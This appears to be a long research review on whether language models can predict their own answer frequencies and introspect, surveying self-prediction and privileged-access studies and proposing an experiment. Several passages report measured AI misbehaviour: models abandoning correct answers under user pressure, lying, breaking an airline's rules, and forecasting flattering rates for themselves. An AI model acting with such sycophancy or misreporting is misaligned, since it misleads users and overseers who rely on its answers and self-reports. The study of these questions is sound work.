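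If a model simulates itself, its predictions should change when its behaviour does. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model already fine-tuned to predict its own answers and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new examples contained no hypothetical questions, but they changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. On held-out prompts where the answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. The comparison is clearer for properties with only two possible values, because every prediction must match either the old answer or the new one. Predictions of ethical stance matched the new answer 76% of the time, and predictions about named options matched it 66%.

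A model that had memorised its earlier answers would have kept predicting the old ones. The new answers might have been easier to guess because they were less varied, but the result held after the researchers adjusted for this (36.3% against 21.3%). The result was similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5 and Llama. However, fine-tuning on more of Claude's answers made the models lose their ability to predict themselves.

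Self-simulation should fail when the answer is long, since one forward pass can't work through hundreds of tokens. In early tests, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to name the main character of a story they would write, estimate how long a reply would be, or predict whether a film review would be positive. Training also didn't significantly improve GPT-4o's predictions of whether it would change its answer if a user replied "Are you sure?" It was right 51% of the time before training and 54% after. It didn't get better at judging whether its answers would be correct, either. On a broad test of situational awareness, the main gain was in a token-prediction task very similar to the training, where its score rose from 0.26 to 0.41.

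A coin flip is short enough for self-simulation, but none of the experiment's prompt sets included random choices with set probabilities.

### Whether the model just answers the quoted question

Sceptical readers of the paper proposed a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning may teach a model to skip the words "suppose you were asked" and treat the rest as an ordinary question, such as "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?" Answering it would take the same kind of two-step reasoning that lets models name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". Llama would then predict its own answers better than GPT-4o does because it would be answering the same question twice. The sceptics think models score poorly before fine-tuning because the hypothetical wording confuses them.

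The researchers replied that the prediction is more than a rephrased answer. "Togo" and "o" are different outputs, and the model has to get from the first to the second without writing anything down. They accepted that the words "if you were asked" might not matter much. But a capable model can learn the name of a president's mother from its training text, and it can't learn which country Llama would name next that way. Even with thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o could not predict this as well as Llama could. This meets the paper's definition of introspection, which requires a model to correctly report a fact about itself that a stronger model does not report when given the same question and the original model's training data.

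Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes privileged access from "second-order" computation, in which a model represents its own processing. Self-simulation provides privileged access, because an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But it doesn't require second-order computation, since the model only computes an answer in the usual way and extracts a property from it.

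Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use arbitrary labels from a set of 50 as the first or second word of its responses. They then asked it questions that were not in the training data, such as "What will my first word likely be?" When its output was restricted to the 50 labels, the model often predicted the right one. Naphade and colleagues conclude that it had learned to reuse its answer to a prompt when asked about that prompt, which suggests that a successful prediction may require little more than this.

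That supports the sceptical explanation, at least for first words. It also makes some of the best scores in Binder and colleagues' experiment less impressive. When the answer is a single word, as in an animal sequence, asking for the first word is the same as asking for the whole answer, which is the trivial task they had wanted to avoid. The results for second characters are more informative because predicting the second character requires a further step.

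Which explanation is right makes little difference for forecasting frequencies. In both, the model works out an answer and reports something about it, so its predictions vary as its answers do. Neither requires the model to estimate how often each answer occurs. One critic proposed a more direct test, in which the model would list its three most likely answers with a probability for each, and the researchers agreed that this was worth trying.

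### Training models to state a rate

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) include a task close to that proposal in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They show a model a prompt and ask for the probability that its response will have some feature, such as a keyword or a certain length. They then compare its answer with the rate in separately sampled responses. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated how likely its code for a programming problem was to call any of a list of built-in functions. It predicted 92%, reasoning that it would almost always use "max", but only one of its five sampled programs called any of them. Five samples are few, but if the true rate had been 92%, a result this low would occur only about once in 5,000 attempts.

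Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models on several kinds of questions about their own behaviour. For questions about rates, they rewarded forecasts more the closer they came to the measured rate. This gives a model direct information about frequencies, unlike Binder and colleagues' training on most likely answers. They scored each model by how much it improved on a simple rule that ignores the prompt. For rates, that rule always forecasts the average. By this measure, training improved overall performance in three families of open models, and some of the gain carried over to kinds of questions that were not in the training. However, tests across models did not consistently indicate privileged access, whereas Llama and GPT-4o had a clear advantage over outsiders in the 2024 experiment.

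Training has also improved other numerical self-reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a study in which models reported how heavily they weighed different factors when making decisions. After fine-tuning on examples of accurate reports, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in another. These figures are for weights the models already had, in domains none of the fine-tuning had covered. The gain is large, but a correlation doesn't show whether the reported numbers are accurate.

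*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both improve substantially, including in a different setting where the prompt contains a planted hint, such as a suggested answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) extends this approach to explanations of a model's internal mechanisms, which it checks with interpretability methods. It finds evidence that models use privileged access to those mechanisms.

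Such training may not generalise widely. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. The models could learn to forecast the recorded behaviour, but the improvement did not transfer broadly to other behaviours, and the training also changed the behaviour they were forecasting.

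## Forecasts by models without special training

Most models have not been trained to predict their own answers. Researchers have asked some of them to do so, mainly for ethical dilemmas, factual questions and program code. The models show some skill, but their forecasts often seem to describe a sensible answer more than the one they later give.

### Ethical dilemmas

Naphade and colleagues built a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. The most relevant test uses ethical dilemmas with two options. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, one for every combination of a moral conflict (such as loyalty against truth), a relationship, a setting and a complication. Three models then gave the probability that they would choose each option, and the researchers kept the 196 dilemmas on which these models disagreed most.

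Each tested model gave its probabilities for A and B in three ways. Its *reasoned answer* was the average over the ten runs with reasoning. It also gave an *immediate answer* and a *forecast* of its reasoned answer, both without reasoning. For the forecast, the model was told that it would soon reason through the dilemma and was asked what probabilities it would end up with.

The researchers computed two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from the reasoned answer to the forecast and one from the reasoned answer to the immediate answer. For example, if the reasoned answers average 70% for A, the forecast is 60%, and the immediate answer is 95%, then the divergence is 0.02 for the forecast and 0.32 for the immediate answer, so the forecast is much closer to the reasoned answers.

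The researchers varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from none to extra high. On average, its forecasts were much closer to the answers it gave after reasoning than its immediate answers were. The researchers consider this definitive evidence that models have some access to the outcome of reasoning they have not yet done.

The evidence is weaker than that, because this measure heavily penalises overconfidence. In the example above, a forecast of 50% would have a divergence of 0.08, a quarter of the immediate answer's, even though it doesn't depend on the dilemma. If the forecasting prompt only makes GPT-5.2 more cautious, its forecasts will look better for the same reason. A constant forecast of 50% would be a useful control, but the paper compares the forecasts only with the immediate answers.

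The researchers examined the internal workings of Qwen3-32B, an open model, to find out what the forecasting prompt changes. They read off a provisional answer at each layer and found that the forecast and the immediate answer diverge at layer 60. At that layer, the model's attention, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets, was more spread out during forecasts. Copying the forecast's attention pattern into the run that produced the immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference in logits between the two.

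They call this effect attention diffusion and conjecture that it produces a broader analysis of the dilemma, similar to what happens when the model reasons. That would explain the better forecasts without assuming any self-knowledge, since a model that analyses a dilemma more thoroughly will tend to give a forecast closer to the answer it would reach by reasoning. The effect leaves about three quarters of the difference unexplained, and it was observed in a different model from the GPT-5.2 result.

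Naphade and colleagues also found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage (p = 0.021). This result pools the dilemmas with three other tasks: predicting a particular word of a reply, working out which prompt led to a given text, and guessing a word from clues. It therefore doesn't show an advantage on the dilemmas alone. The comparison did not include GPT-5.2, and the other models had no records of the target model's behaviour to learn from.

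### Stated probabilities and actual choices

The dilemma test has a more basic limitation. Its "actual" result is the probability that the model writes down after reasoning, not how often it chooses A. If a model wrote 60% for A at the end of all ten runs, a forecast of 60% would be perfect, even though the model might have chosen A every time if the prompt had asked for a choice. This is plausible because GPT-4o described a 70/30 split accurately and still answered A in all 200 calls.

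The test shows at most that a model can predict what probability it will state later. It doesn't show whether the model can predict how often it will choose each option. Testing that would require asking for a choice at the end of each run and counting the results. The researchers looked for dilemmas on which different models disagree, but this doesn't ensure that a single model's answers will vary between runs.

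When a model states percentages for its answers, it can even be wrong about which answer is the most common. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, gave three open models questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They compared the percentages each model wrote for the options with the token probabilities of the option letters, which determine what the model answers. When the prompt didn't ask the model to speak for a particular group, the written percentages and the token probabilities had the same top option for 68% of the questions with Qwen2.5-72B, 61% with Llama-3.1-70B and 56% with OLMo-3.1-32B. The written percentages were also spread much more evenly than the token probabilities.

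Liu and colleagues treat these percentages as the model's knowledge of people's opinions. They did not ask the models how often they would give each answer, so the percentages were not self-forecasts. If used as forecasts, the percentages would get the model's most likely answer wrong on 32% to 44% of the questions.

### Summaries of possible answers

Kirchhof and colleagues came closer to a self-forecast when they asked models to summarise, in words, all the answers they might give to a factual question. Comparing a sentence with a whole distribution of answers is difficult, so they devised a score called SelfReflect, which works like a missing-word test:

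1. The model under test gives 50 sampled answers to a question, and separately a summary.
2. The researchers sample another answer from it and hide one word.
3. A second model, the judge, predicts the hidden word after reading the 50 answers.
4. The judge predicts the same word again after reading only the summary.
5. The score is the distance between the judge's two sets of predictions, averaged over many words, answers and questions.

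A low score means the summary is about as informative as the 50 answers. If some answers name Toulouse but the summary mentions only Paris, the judge will be too sure of Paris when the hidden word is a city, which raises the score.

The score works well for comparing summaries. In 94% of cases, a complete summary scored higher than one that left out some possibilities or details, and the score agreed with human raters almost as well as they agreed with each other. It is less precise about exact frequencies. On individual multiple-choice questions, its ranking of summaries correlated at only 0.66 with a ranking based on the true distance between the probabilities.

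The researchers tested 20 models, including four trained to reason. As a baseline, they used each model's single most likely answer in place of a summary. The table gives some of the results, in thousandths.

| Model | Most likely answer only | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
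| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Simply asking for a summary rarely helped. Only two of the 20 models, both small, beat the baseline by at least a thousandth. The larger models generally wrote worse summaries when they reasoned first, and all four models trained to reason did worse than their baselines.

One reason is that the baseline is hard to beat. For half of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time, so the ideal summary just names that answer. Yet on 36% of the questions, its reasoned summary offered several different answers although its sampled answers all agreed. It seems to have listed answers that could plausibly be right, including some that it would almost never give. The percentages in Liu and colleagues' study were also too evenly spread, and a model would make a similar mistake if it forecast 50% heads but nearly always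 said heads.

The summaries improved when the model sampled several answers and then summarised them. With 20 samples, the summaries beat the baseline for every model except the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B. The sampled answers are then in the prompt, so the model only has to identify the common ones.

Summarising sampled answers is observing past outputs rather than forecasting, and it doesn't require self-knowledge. Human volunteers who summarised sampled answers from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, and the model scored 88 on the same questions. A model could measure its own frequencies this way if it can make trial calls, though this would take extra time and leave some sampling error. It couldn't do so from a single prompt with no record of other calls.

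*B-score* (2025) found that models asked for a random choice favour one answer less strongly when they can see their own earlier answers. The models can react to those answers, so the improvement doesn't show that they could have predicted their bias beforehand.

### Direct forecasts of rates

No published study appears to have asked a model how often it will say heads or pick 7, and then counted its answers. Blandfort and Pawar collected forecasts of behaviour rates across many situations, but the behaviours were not random choices with set probabilities.

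The closest match is the test by Zeng and colleagues in which a model forecasts how often its response will have some feature. The question is explicitly about repeated calls. For code, the prompt begins "If you wrote code for this multiple times with resampling", and the model has to give a probability.

When Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly forecast 92%, its written reasoning mentioned a manual comparison as an alternative to the built-in function "max". The model treated this alternative as rare because "max" is the idiomatic choice, but used it in four of its five programs. Its reasoning relied on how programmers usually write, which would have been a reasonable basis for forecasting a stranger's code.

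Zeng and colleagues score a rate forecast as 1 minus the squared error, so this forecast scores 0.48. A forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge of the model, would have scored 0.91 on the same item. The 18 models they tested showed limited skill across several kinds of questions when compared with a simple rule that ignores the prompt, and more capable models were not consistently better.

Strong models can also fail to predict a nearly certain change in their own behaviour. In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10. When asked beforehand, both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

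*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes another test, in which models had to predict which of two rules they would follow when both applied equally well. All the models did only slightly better than chance. That choice is arbitrary, much like picking a random number, but the models were predicting a rule rather than a frequency, so the result is only weak evidence about coin flips.

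### A minimal experiment

A small experiment could test forecasts of random choices directly. The counts that Jang and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o show how large the errors would be if a model just repeated the requested probabilities as its forecast:

| Prompt and most common answer | Requested frequency | Actual frequency | TV of a forecast that repeats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip: heads | 50% | 85% | 0.35 |
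| 70% A and 30% B: A | 70% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Number from 1 to 10: 7 | 10% | 97% | 0.87 |
| Number from 1 to 100: 42 | 1% | 78% | at least 0.77 |

These gaps are so large that even a rough forecast would be informative. The experimenter would send each prompt in 500 fresh conversations at a temperature of 1, which gives a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. For choices between two options, the experimenter could use Foster's 12 prompt versions, with a separate count and forecast for each.

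In a separate conversation, the experimenter would quote the exact prompt and ask a question such as "If 1,000 separate conversations each received this prompt, with no memory of the others, what percentage would give each answer?" The question should state the temperature and include a category for invalid replies. It shouldn't mention bias, because a hint that models are biased could lead the model to forecast a bias it has no information about.

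A forecast is a sampled output, so the experimenter should collect perhaps 50 forecasts per prompt and report their spread as well as their average. The main condition would forbid reasoning before the forecast. A second condition could allow it, and the transcripts would show whether the model writes out trial flips and counts them.

The controls would be questions about the requested distribution, questions about AI models in general, and other models' forecasts of the target model's answers. They matter especially for newer models, whose training data may include reports that chatbots tend to choose 42.

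The choice of prompts can also help rule out general knowledge. Numbers from 1 to 10 are a poor test because 7 is popular with people as well as models. Ansari cites surveys in which 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. Numbers from 1 to 20 are a better test because a forecast based on folklore would usually be wrong. People often describe 17 as the typical "random" choice in that range, but it was the most likely answer in only 2 of Ansari's 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format, compared with 12 for 14 and 8 for 13. The five other model families that Jang and colleagues tested favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1 when choosing between 1 and 100.

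*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 simple requests for one-word answers, usually eight times each. "Name a tree" would be useless for testing self-knowledge, since 95% of answers were "oak". Asking for a country or a reptile would be more useful, because models disagreed much more and the most common answer to each made up about 30% of responses.

The most useful prompts are those that one model reliably answers differently from the rest. When Parikh asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs, whereas the usual answer across models is cheddar. If Fable forecast mostly cheddar, it would probably be relying on what AI models or people tend to say. If it forecast mostly gouda, and other models predicting Fable's answers did not, that would suggest Fable had some information about its own answers.

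Naming a model's most common answer is easier than forecasting how often the model gives it. When a model gives one answer almost every time, a forecast of 100% for that answer will be almost exactly right, even if the model forecasts 100% for every prompt. The experiment therefore also needs prompts whose most common answer has an intermediate frequency, such as the request for a random letter, to which GPT-4o answered G 47% of the time.

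## Whether a forecast reflects the model itself or AI models in general

A model can forecast its own answers correctly using only general information about AI models. Nearly every model answers "oak" when told to name a tree, so any other model could forecast that answer, and so could a person who had read about chatbots. Developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, so the models share many habits, and a good general theory of AI assistants is enough to predict much of what any one of them does.

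Privileged access would go beyond a general theory of how AI models behave. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares it to hunger, which people notice in themselves without watching how they behave. A general theory fails to predict answer frequencies wherever a model is unusual. When asked for a number up to 100, GPT-4o usually says 42 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 says 47, so no single forecast for AI models in general can be right for both.

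### A near-identical model as the control

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 open models' statements about language with the probabilities the models assign to text. None of the models had been trained in self-prediction.

One experiment used pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. The researchers measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences, which shows which one the model is more likely to write. For the prompted measure, they asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", which it answered with "1" or "2". They took the difference between the log probabilities of the two replies and averaged it over both orders of the sentences.

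The models' prompted preferences and sentence probabilities both usually favoured the grammatical sentence. On the pairs where the models disagreed, however, the correlation between a model's prompted preferences and its own sentence probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

The researchers then compared each model's prompted preferences with every other model's sentence probabilities. If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should fit those probabilities best. But they would also fit better simply because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. To separate these explanations, the researchers included versions of OLMo-2 whose training differed only in its random starting point. These versions are almost as similar to each other as a model is to itself, so if one version's answers fit its own probabilities much better than another version's, similarity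 could not explain the difference.

The models showed no advantage in predicting themselves, since their answers matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model about as well as their own. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by 0.03. The result was the same when the researchers asked the models to choose the better of two next words in 4,000 passages, half of which were nonsense sentences or random strings of words with no correct continuation.

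Song and colleagues use this result to question earlier evidence of self-access, including Binder and colleagues' finding that Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted them after the same training. GPT-4o may have done worse because the two models come from different companies and learned from different data, and training on Llama's answers may not have been enough to make up for those differences. A model more similar to Llama would have provided a fairer comparison.

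This is a good objection, but it doesn't settle the matter. In the same study, GPT-4 also predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it, and both models come from the same company. But nobody has measured how similar they are.

In the language experiments, Song and colleagues asked models which word was a better continuation. A model can answer this well from its knowledge of English, without consulting its own probabilities. Asking which word the model itself would be more likely to write would test self-knowledge more directly. Song and colleagues also accept that larger commercial models might give a different result.

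### Forecasts of behaviour in many situations

Blandfort and Pawar used a different control, asking models about their own behaviour and then asking the same questions about AI agents in general. Their nine evaluations cover behaviour such as treating demographic groups differently, lying under pressure, and breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

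Each evaluation contains several situations, each with a measured rate. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a situation is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. The forecaster predicts the rate for each subject, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A forecaster that predicts the same rate for every situation scores zero.

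| Information available | Source of the forecast | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI in general | 0.16 |
| The model's rates in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's rates in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
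| The exact test questions | The model, about AI in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Average of other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Average of those rates | 0.53 |

Forecasts improved when models had more information, but not when the question was about the model itself. With the exact test questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer test compares each model's forecasts about itself with every model's behaviour. These forecasts correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, so they described other models almost as well.

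Low correlations could also come from noisy measurements, so Blandfort and Pawar compared them with the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. To estimate the ceiling, they simulated measuring each model's rates twice with the same number of samples and took the square root of the correlation between the two sets of results. For example, if the two sets correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a forecaster that scores 0.24 reaches 30% of it. Models that saw the exact test questions and forecast their own behaviour reached a median of 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains only a small part of the failure.

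Another possibility is that there was little to know about any particular model. To check this, the researchers estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to it:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 0.44. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for exam accuracy to about 0.97 for the airline agents. The estimate for exam accuracy is low because models tend to do badly on the same subjects.

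Self-knowledge had the most room to improve forecasts in the two airline evaluations. There, models' answers about themselves predicted their behavior better than their answers about AI models in general, with correlations of 0.11 versus −0.09 for breaking the rules and 0.22 versus 0.02 for passing the customer to a human. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because each model was tested in only seven situations and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21, respectively).

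Across all evaluations, a model's forecasts from the exact questions had a partial correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour after the researchers accounted for how the other models behaved on average. This could reflect a trace of self-knowledge, or it could come from clues in the questions that any careful reader would notice but that this group's average behaviour did not capture.

### Flattering forecasts and larger models

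Models forecast different rates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When models saw the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they forecast higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory.

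Nobody has tested whether models' forecasts of their own random choices have a similar bias toward flattering descriptions. Calling a model's simulated coin flips "fair" is more flattering than calling them "biased", so a model with this bias might forecast close to 50% heads however often it says heads.

Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their forecasts from a description had a correlation only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible. When shown the exact questions, the larger models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32, but the larger models' forecasts fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Any improvement therefore seems to come from a better understanding of AI assistants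 in general.

These results concern rates across situations, not answer frequencies for a single prompt. A model that abandons 30% of its correct answers in law may abandon the same ones every time. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this difference affects what information a model could have about its own behavior. The forward pass that produces an answer to one prompt contains information about that answer. The rate over 20 law questions is a pattern across all of them, so no single forward pass contains it. A model could therefore be poor at forecasting its sycophancy in law and still be good at forecasting how often it answers "heads" to a single prompt.

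### Clues in the prompt

A model can also appear to have access to its internal state when the wording of the prompt reveals the answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) re-examined experiments in which models had appeared to report their own internal activity.

In one study, Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activity while it read short descriptions of people's actions, such as telling a crying baby that they loved her. They sorted the descriptions into two groups according to that activity, then showed the model some descriptions with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. It did better than chance, so it appeared to have access to its own activity.

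Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do the same task using only the input words. Its input was the average of the vectors that represent each description's words before the model processes them. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model, so the task did not require access to the model's internal activity. In another version, they made the groups unrelated to the descriptions' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common group, although the groups still reflected its internal activity.

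They found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where a prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for instance by presenting Rome as the capital of France. The model had to report, on a three-level scale, how strongly its internal activity favoured each answer. Llama 3 70B chose the right level 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that saw only the two words, "France" and "Rome" in this example, scored 50% and 55%. The comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from hundreds of examples and the model from only 30, but it shows that those two words contain much of the information needed to choose the right level.

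The tests cannot distinguish reading the prompt from observing internal activity, so they don't prove that the models relied on the wording. An experimenter could apply the same control to answer frequencies by training a simple predictor on many prompts and the frequencies they produced, then checking whether the model's self-forecasts are more accurate. The predictor has to be simple because a model's answer probabilities always depend on the prompt and settings, so a sufficiently elaborate predictor, such as a copy of the model, could calculate them exactly.

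Models' reports of their own sampling temperature are another example. Comşa and Shanahan had reported that a model could tell, after writing a sentence, whether its temperature was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none did better than chance.

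The sampling program applies the temperature outside the model, so the temperature can affect the model only through the words the program has already drawn. A model that hasn't yet produced any text has no information about the temperature, so a prompt that asks for a self-forecast has to include it.

### Confidence in being right

Models can state how confident they are in an answer, but this differs from forecasting how often they will give it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and rated how likely each answer was to be correct, on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The average log probability of the tokens in the answer explained only 4.9% of the variance in these ratings, and six measures of token probability combined explained only 10%.

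A confidence rating measures how likely the model thinks its answer is to be correct, which can differ from how likely the model is to give that answer. Suppose a model knows nothing about an obscure novel and guesses the same author every time. The frequency of that answer is 100%, but the model's confidence in it should be low. Now suppose that it names the US capital as "Washington" in half of its replies and "Washington, DC" in the other half. Each text has a probability of only 50%, but the model should be almost certain that either is correct. A large gap between stated confidence and token probability can therefore be reasonable, and doesn't by itself show that the model doesn't know its own probabilities.

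Kumaran and colleagues found signs that Gemma's confidence comes from evaluating the finished answer. The model's internal activity just after the answer explained a further 38% of the variance in its confidence ratings, and altering that activity changed the ratings. Altering the activity just before the answer, which determines the probabilities of the first token, had no effect on them. So the ratings did not seem to come from the probabilities that produced the answer. The experiment leaves open whether the model could report those probabilities if asked.

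Researchers separately debate whether stated confidence or token probability is the better guide to correctness. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that reach opposite conclusions and shows that which one does better can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answers. Neither conclusion would be very relevant to random choices, which have no correct answer.

### The case for privileged access

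The main evidence that a forecast reflects the model itself is that models sometimes predict their own outputs better than other models predict them. Binder and colleagues found this in fine-tuned models, and Naphade and colleagues found a smaller advantage in models without special training.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic interprets such results alongside the work of Song and colleagues. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and suggests this is because each model has access to the concepts it has learned. For example, Llama's choice of the next country in a list depends on associations it picked up in training. Llama can use those associations to predict its choice, whereas GPT-4o has to guess at them. But Llama can do this without observing its own processing.

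This view is compatible with the near-twin result, because a near-twin has learned almost the same associations and so should predict the original model almost as well as the original predicts itself. What Song and colleagues call similarity may be much the same as what Lindsey calls access to learned concepts.

Lindsey also reports more direct evidence of introspection. In the experiment, Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. The models reported noticing something unusual before they mentioned the concept, so they could not have inferred the change from their own words.

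In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues repeated this experiment on open models and added a condition where they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its internal activity unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected the real interventions, often reported an intervention in this condition too. The models still failed to tell the two cases apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate option. They may have noticed only that something was odd. Reliably detecting an added concept would still fall far short of detecting an 85% probability of "heads".

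Other comparisons between models have produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model was trained on records of its own behaviour and, separately, on records of the other's. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, however, found an advantage for the model itself. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed.

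Answer length may explain part of the conflict. Binder and colleagues found that models had the clearest advantage in predicting themselves when the question concerned properties of short answers. Other models did as well when the question concerned a rate over many prompts or the effect of an edit on a longer reply. A coin flip is a short answer, so an advantage in self-prediction is more plausible there than the results of Blandfort and Pawar alone would suggest.

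### Evidence and definitions

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. It is not known whether a fine-tuned model would still have an advantage over a near-twin trained on the same records, or whether the advantage that Naphade and colleagues found would remain if the outside models could study the target's past answers. No one has checked whether any self-advantage extends to the frequencies of random choices.

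Other disagreements are about what deserves the name "introspection", and no experiment on its own can settle those. Suppose a model correctly forecasts 85% heads by working out internally how it would respond to the prompt. The researchers would classify this success differently:

| Source | What introspection requires | Whether this forecast counts |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Knowledge of oneself that does not come from training data alone | Yes |
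| Song, Lederman and colleagues | A more reliable method than any that an outsider could use at the same or lower computational cost | Depends on the outsider's options |
| *Can LLMs Introspect?* | Privileged access, and a representation of the model's own processing | No, because it meets only the first requirement |
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | An internal recognition of the model's own current state | No, it is "self-modeling" |

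The definition based on compute gives odd results for coin flips. Anyone who can see a model's logits can run the prompt once and calculate the exact probability of "heads", which takes no more compute than asking the model for a forecast. Even a perfect forecast would therefore not count as introspection. If the provider hides the logits, an outsider would need hundreds of calls to estimate the probability as precisely, and the same forecast could count. The forecast could also count if the model reasons before answering, because a single run would not give the frequencies, even to someone who can see every logit.

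## What a model would need to know to correct its own error

Suppose a prompt asks a model to say heads half the time, and the model correctly forecasts that it will say heads in 75% of calls. It should presumably aim for less than 50%, but the forecast doesn't show how much less. That depends on how its rate of heads changes with the requested probability.

### The execution map

A model's *execution map*, g(p), is the frequency with which the model gives an answer when the prompt asks for that answer with probability p. The map applies to one exact wording of the prompt and one set of sampling settings. A perfect sampler has g(p) = p. To give an answer with frequency q, any other model has to find a p for which g(p) = q and aim for p instead of q.

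Suppose a model that aims to produce an output with probability p actually produces it with probability g(p). To produce it with probability q, the model needs a p for which g(p) = q. At least one exists if g is continuous and q lies between g(0) and g(1). For example, if g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², a model that aims for 50% produces 75%. To produce 50%, it should aim for about 29%, since solving 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.5 gives p = 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.29.

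Subtracting the error is less accurate. The model overshoots by 25 points when asked for 50%, so it might aim for 25% instead, but it would then produce about 44%. In a proof about sampling methods, Xiao and colleagues treat a model's probability as the correct one plus an error term. In that form, g(p) = p + e(p), and subtraction works only if e(p) is the same at the old and new requests. Here it is 25 points at 50% and about 19 points at 25%.

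Foster measured nine points on the execution maps of several real models. The table gives eight of those points, each as the percentage of replies that chose the letter named in the instruction. Qwen and Nemotron answered immediately, and Haiku reasoned first.

| Requested | Qwen3.8, named letter listed first | Qwen3.8, named letter listed second | Nemotron 3.5, named letter listed second | Claude Haiku 5.5, named letter listed first |
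|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 16% | 74% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 83% | 0% |
| 25% | 20% | 22% | 90% | 0% |
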